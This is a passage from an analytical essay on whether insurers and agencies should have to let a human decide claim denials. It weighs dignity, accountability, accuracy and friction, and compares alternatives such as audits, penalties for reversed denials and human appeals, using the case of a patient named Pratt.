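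People who care about human review could also pay for it, if insurers offered it. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, replies that when customers buy a policy, they know very little about how the insurer handles claims. He also argues that an insurer that automates denials may damage trust in insurance generally, which mostly harms others. He adds that no insurer seems to market cheaper coverage in return for fully automated decisions. The lack of such offers is weak evidence of what customers want, since few companies would advertise any method of refusing claims.

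Suppose an insurer offered Pratt $200 off her premium if she let a program decide her claims. If her right to a human rests on her preference, she should be free to take the discount. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation suggests they would be better off. On that view, Pratt couldn't give up her right even if she preferred the discount, so the right must rest on something other than her preference.

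### The injury of an unread claim

Schwarcz offers a stronger reason to take the preference seriously: it responds to a real injury. If no person considers a claim, he argues, the insurer judges the policyholder without seeing her and signals that neither she nor her loss deserves anyone's attention. She can upload documents, but nobody listens to her. The insurer also lets her down when she is vulnerable, after she has paid for protection against this kind of trouble. In his view, all of this harms her even if the denial is correct.

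Huq doubts that people are always more respectful than programs. In a busy benefits office, an applicant may have to let a powerful stranger go through her failings in a few minutes, and he may simply dislike her. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a discussion of Huq's article in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese points out that some people already choose to avoid human contact. He cites eBay's automated system for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. Its users are apparently more inclined to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. But eBay customers can usually afford to lose a dispute, and they may not care much who decides it.

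Schwarcz considers the objection that discomfort with machines may not last, since millions of people use language models for emotional support and many feel understood. He replies that someone who asks a program for advice keeps control of her own life, whereas whoever decides her insurance claim has power over what she can have. This explains why claims decisions matter more than advice, but not why a person has to make them, since Pratt has no more control over an insurer's physician than over its software.

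The experiments on denials also conflict, so the injury may be common in some settings and rare in others. Where it does occur, nominal review wouldn't prevent it, because if Pratt is wronged when nobody looks at her case, she is still wronged when a physician signs the denial without looking.

### Reasons the software was not built to weigh

A patient may have a good reason for payment that the software's designers didn't anticipate. If a program can take into account only what its designers prepared it for, and a person can listen to any reason, patients should be able to explain their reasons to a person.

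Huq discusses a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case and Pratt's show that someone needs to correct errors, but neither involved a reason the rules had failed to foresee. Pratt's policy already makes an exception for nerve damage, and a better program would have found the note about her foot.

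A patient with a heart condition that makes physical therapy dangerous would fit the argument better. If her policy requires six weeks of therapy with no exceptions, her doctor's letter gives a good reason that doesn't count under the rule. A human reviewer can help her only if the insurer lets the reviewer depart from the rule. Huq similarly argues that when the law fixes in advance which facts matter to a public agency's decision, new facts can't change the outcome, whoever hears them.

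The premise about software is also weaker than it was in 2020. A language model can read the letter about the patient's heart even if nobody designed a field for that information. The insurer would still have to test whether the model gives such letters enough weight.

Huq has further doubts about letting people appeal to a human. Whether people appeal may depend more on their wealth and education than on the strength of their case, and some will win money they should not have. He would rather improve the program for everyone and worries that correcting cases one at a time will delay this. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes, however, that challenging a single decision can uncover an error that affects many. The Arkansas lawsuit uncovered such an error, but the Australian tribunals' rulings against income averaging didn't stop Robodebt. An appeal protects other people only if someone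 has to look for the same error in their cases.

Citron argued in 2008 that automation required a new "technological due process". She wrote that hearings lose much of their value when people get poor notice and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. She also thought that *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US courts' usual test of how much process the government must provide, was poorly suited to software. The test weighs the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefits. Paying an expert $100,000 to find out why a program had cut one person's benefits by $3,000 would seem a bad bargain in that person's case, even if the same fault had cut 500 people's benefits by that amount and finding it would recover $1.5 million.

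*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. Combining the two meets part of Huq's objection, because an agency could both hear Catherine Taylor's challenge and fix the background check.

### Someone to answer for the decision

When an insurer wrongly refuses a scan, someone should be held accountable. A program can't lose a license or testify under oath, so it seems that a person should make the decision and sign it.

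Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight tends to put the blame on the wrong person. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use or supply the system. He cites Elish (2019) on the long history of operators taking the blame for technical failures caused by more powerful people's decisions.

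Pratt's physician could end up in the same position. She signed the denial, but executives chose the software, decided what it would show her and set her workload. The company can be held liable without her signature, as industry representatives themselves argued in Florida.

Making a reviewer answer for her decisions can also discourage her from disagreeing with the software. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI recommend rulings on unemployment benefits, based on hearing transcripts and evidence, so that a ruling takes five minutes instead of three hours. A referee who agrees with the recommended decision signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but a busy referee can avoid the trouble by signing. The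 department could reduce this temptation by also investigating a random sample of cases where the referee agreed.

Schwarcz would hold the company responsible through the law of bad faith, which allows policyholders to recover more than the insurer originally owed if it handled their claims unreasonably. Without this law, an insurer could profit from refusing valid claims if enough people gave up. If it refused 100 valid claims for $10,000 each and only ten customers sued and won, it would pay $100,000 instead of the $1 million it owed, leaving aside legal costs.

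In nearly every state, customers who sue an insurer for bad faith must show at least that the denial was wrong. Schwarcz wants courts to give more weight to how insurers reach their decisions, and to treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human oversight as powerful evidence of bad faith. Some states might let customers sue over the process even if the denial was correct. Others might treat the lack of meaningful human review as initial evidence that the insurer was reckless.

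Courts would then have to tell real review from nominal review, and Schwarcz admits that no institution has yet done this well. What matters is how the reviewer thought about the case, which courts can judge only from outward signs:

- A minimum review time encourages reviewers to watch the clock.
- A reviewer can open a file without reading it.
- Override rates are ambiguous.
- Software can write the notes that are supposed to prove a person thought about the case.

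Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog that sides with policyholders, says a trained adjuster should look at all the facts, consider what the policyholder provided, have authority to disagree with the software, and explain the decision clearly. Those standards are reasonable, but they raise the same problem of proof. Schwarcz thinks courts could at least condemn the extreme cases and work out the rest gradually. His proposal would not apply to the more than 150 million Americans with employer health plans under ERISA, because that law blocks state bad faith claims.

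### Slowing mass denial

Software lets an insurer or agency issue far more denials than its staff could consider, because each additional denial costs almost nothing. Requiring a person to spend time on each one would limit the number.

The effect could be large. ProPublica reported that Cigna's physicians spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. At that rate, one physician could sign 300,000 denials in 100 hours. At 15 minutes each, the same denials would take 75,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 215 physicians. An insurer facing that expense might well pay many of the smaller claims without contesting them.

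Huq accepts that a right to a human decision would create friction of this kind, but says that whether this is desirable depends on what the friction slows down. It would slow right denials as well as wrong ones. If a review costs $40, an insurer has a reason to pay every $30 claim, valid or not, and to keep refusing $5,000 claims. Patients may also wait longer for a decision. A penalty for each wrong denial would be better targeted, provided someone could identify the wrong ones.

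### Errors, inconsistency and false confidence

Huq's main argument against the requirement concerns accuracy:

1. A fair system keeps mistakes low across all cases but can't promise the right answer in each one.
2. In the kinds of decision that suit software, programs often make fewer mistakes than people, and human review often adds more mistakes than it removes.
3. For those decisions, people should therefore have a right to a good program, which he calls a "well-calibrated machine decision", instead of a right to a human.

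He limits this to decisions that software is suited to, excluding those with an ethical component and those for which there is too little data. Some judgments of medical necessity would probably fall outside his argument for both reasons. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly that people who cite flawed human judgment as a reason to use machines overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

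The second premise also depends on how well the program and the reviewer perform and how serious each kind of mistake is, as the arithmetic of review shows. Huq reminds supporters of review that a wrongly paid benefit can leave less for someone in greater need. That argument is good when a welfare program has a fixed budget, but less persuasive when the cost of a $500 scan is spread over everyone's premiums.

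Human judgment also makes decisions less consistent. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq compares to a simple algorithm. Sentencing differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. If claims reviewers vary in the same way, two patients with the same symptoms and the same policy will get different answers. But consistency has little value if the rule is wrong and the program misses every patient's dragging foot, as it missed Pratt's.

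Green thinks oversight rules also do harm by making poor programs seem safe enough to use. His example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, so long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. He concludes only that the presence of a person shouldn't excuse a bad program, not that agencies should let programs run without people.

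Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect dignity. He thinks keeping a human in the loop is no longer enough, so he wants the law to support people's control over decisions in other ways.

Insurers generally say that a person already makes the important decisions. According to Schwarcz, most say that their tools only help human reviewers work more efficiently, consistently or accurately, and that full automation is mainly for simple approvals. Cohere Health describes its Medicare reviews in Texas similarly.

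If this is true, a law requiring a person to decide denials should cost insurers little, because they already comply. If real review would be expensive, their reviewers are probably not doing much of it now. Proving compliance could still be costly, even for a careful insurer. Schwarcz expects his own proposal could lead to more lawsuits, including class actions, and that some insurers might settle even when their process was fair. Customers would eventually pay for these lawsuits and settlements through higher premiums.

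### Preferences that change with information

Suppose Pratt wants a physician to decide because she imagines one reading her chart. If she learned that the physician would see only a summary for a few seconds, she might stop caring who signed the letter. Her preference is therefore poor support for a law that guarantees only a physician's signature, since that law wouldn't give her the careful reader she wanted.

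Public acceptance of automated decisions should also count for less when it is uninformed. Choi and Chao's participants reacted less negatively to losing a dispute when an AI decided it, but a reminder that such systems can learn managers' biases may have weakened this effect. An insurer can't fairly dismiss the demand for a human as uninformed and then treat a lack of complaints about its software as approval, when its customers know equally little about either.

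Some preferences for human decisions persist when people are better informed. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment saw an error rate for every hiring system and still strongly preferred those in which a human decided. They didn't know how carefully the human worked, so the experiment shows only that their preference could persist when they knew one important fact, the error rate.

More information doesn't always make a preference wiser, because people can change their minds after one shocking news story without learning how common the problem is. A fairer test would give policyholders figures on how often the program and the reviewers each make mistakes, how long a review takes, how long patients wait and how much human review adds to premiums. Researchers could show these figures to a random half of a panel that included people with recent denials, then compare the two halves.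 If support for a human requirement stayed high among those who had seen the figures, legislators would have a much better reason to act on it.

Coglianese thinks preferences may change on their own, to the point where people demand a right to have a machine decide. That may happen, but it's no reason to ignore what people want now. Legislators could allow for it by giving a law requiring human decisions an expiry date, which would force them to look at the evidence again.

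Until someone runs such a test, the preference is enough to justify inexpensive measures, such as telling patients that software was used and giving them a person to contact. It can also be a reasonable basis for requiring a human decision when people and software are about equally accurate. But it doesn't justify a rule that would cause more patients to lose care their policies cover.

### What the alternatives would fix

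Legislators can also address wrong denials directly, with or without a rule that a person must decide.

| Measure | What it could fix | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of randomly sampled denials | Wrong denials that nobody appeals, and errors repeated across many claims | Patients who need an answer now |
| Penalties tied to reversals | The profit in wrong denials | Wrong denials that nobody appeals, unless the penalty is large |
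| Automatic approval, human-only denial | Delays in clear cases, and denials that no person considered | Nominal review and bad coverage rules |
| Right to a human appeal | Errors the patient can point out | Patients too ill or too confused to appeal |
| Proof of accuracy before use | Programs that make too many mistakes | Faults that appear later |

Huq prefers audits to reviewing cases one at a time. Audits would also produce information that insurers may lack, since Mello and colleagues report that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias. An audit wouldn't help Pratt unless the insurer had to reopen cases like hers when auditors found a pattern.

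Penalties have to be large if few people appeal. Let C be the cost of the care and p the chance that a wrong denial is appealed and reversed. The insurer keeps C if the denial stands, and pays a penalty F on top of C if it doesn't. Compared with approving the request, its expected gain is

(1 − p)·C − p·F

An insurer no longer gains from wrongly denying claims when the penalty for each reversed denial is F = C·(1 − p)/p, where C is the cost of the claim and p is the share of wrong denials that are reversed. For a $1,000 scan, the penalty would be $1,000 if half of wrong denials are reversed, but $9,000 if only one in ten is. Penalties that large would give an insurer a strong reason to fight every appeal, so an independent reviewer would need to decide the appeals. The law should also exempt reversals that result from documents the insurer had never received.

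Insurers already commonly automate approvals and leave denials to people. Lemonade reported that about 55% of its claims approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025. Schwarcz hopes stronger bad faith law would encourage more insurers to work this way. Patients with clear cases get faster answers, but when a request goes to a person, the patient's protection depends on how well that person reviews it.

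A right to a human appeal costs less, because people review only the cases that patients appeal. But as Green points out, it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. Pratt could use it, but a patient recovering from a stroke, whose denial depends on a billing code, may not know what to say.

Green proposes that before an agency uses a program, it should have to write a report showing that the program suits the decision and that evidence supports any planned human oversight. The public would have to approve the report. A reliable program could mostly handle decisions that need little discretion, such as whether a policy is in force. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the program is unreliable, people alone should make the decision.

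Michigan's fraud program would surely have failed such a test. Robodebt's arithmetic would have passed a check for accuracy, but the scheme should have failed because it relied on averaged income. The result for a program like the one that read Pratt's chart would depend on the test cases. If every sample chart listed nerve damage under its own heading, the program could score perfectly and still miss a dragging foot mentioned in a paragraph about sleep.
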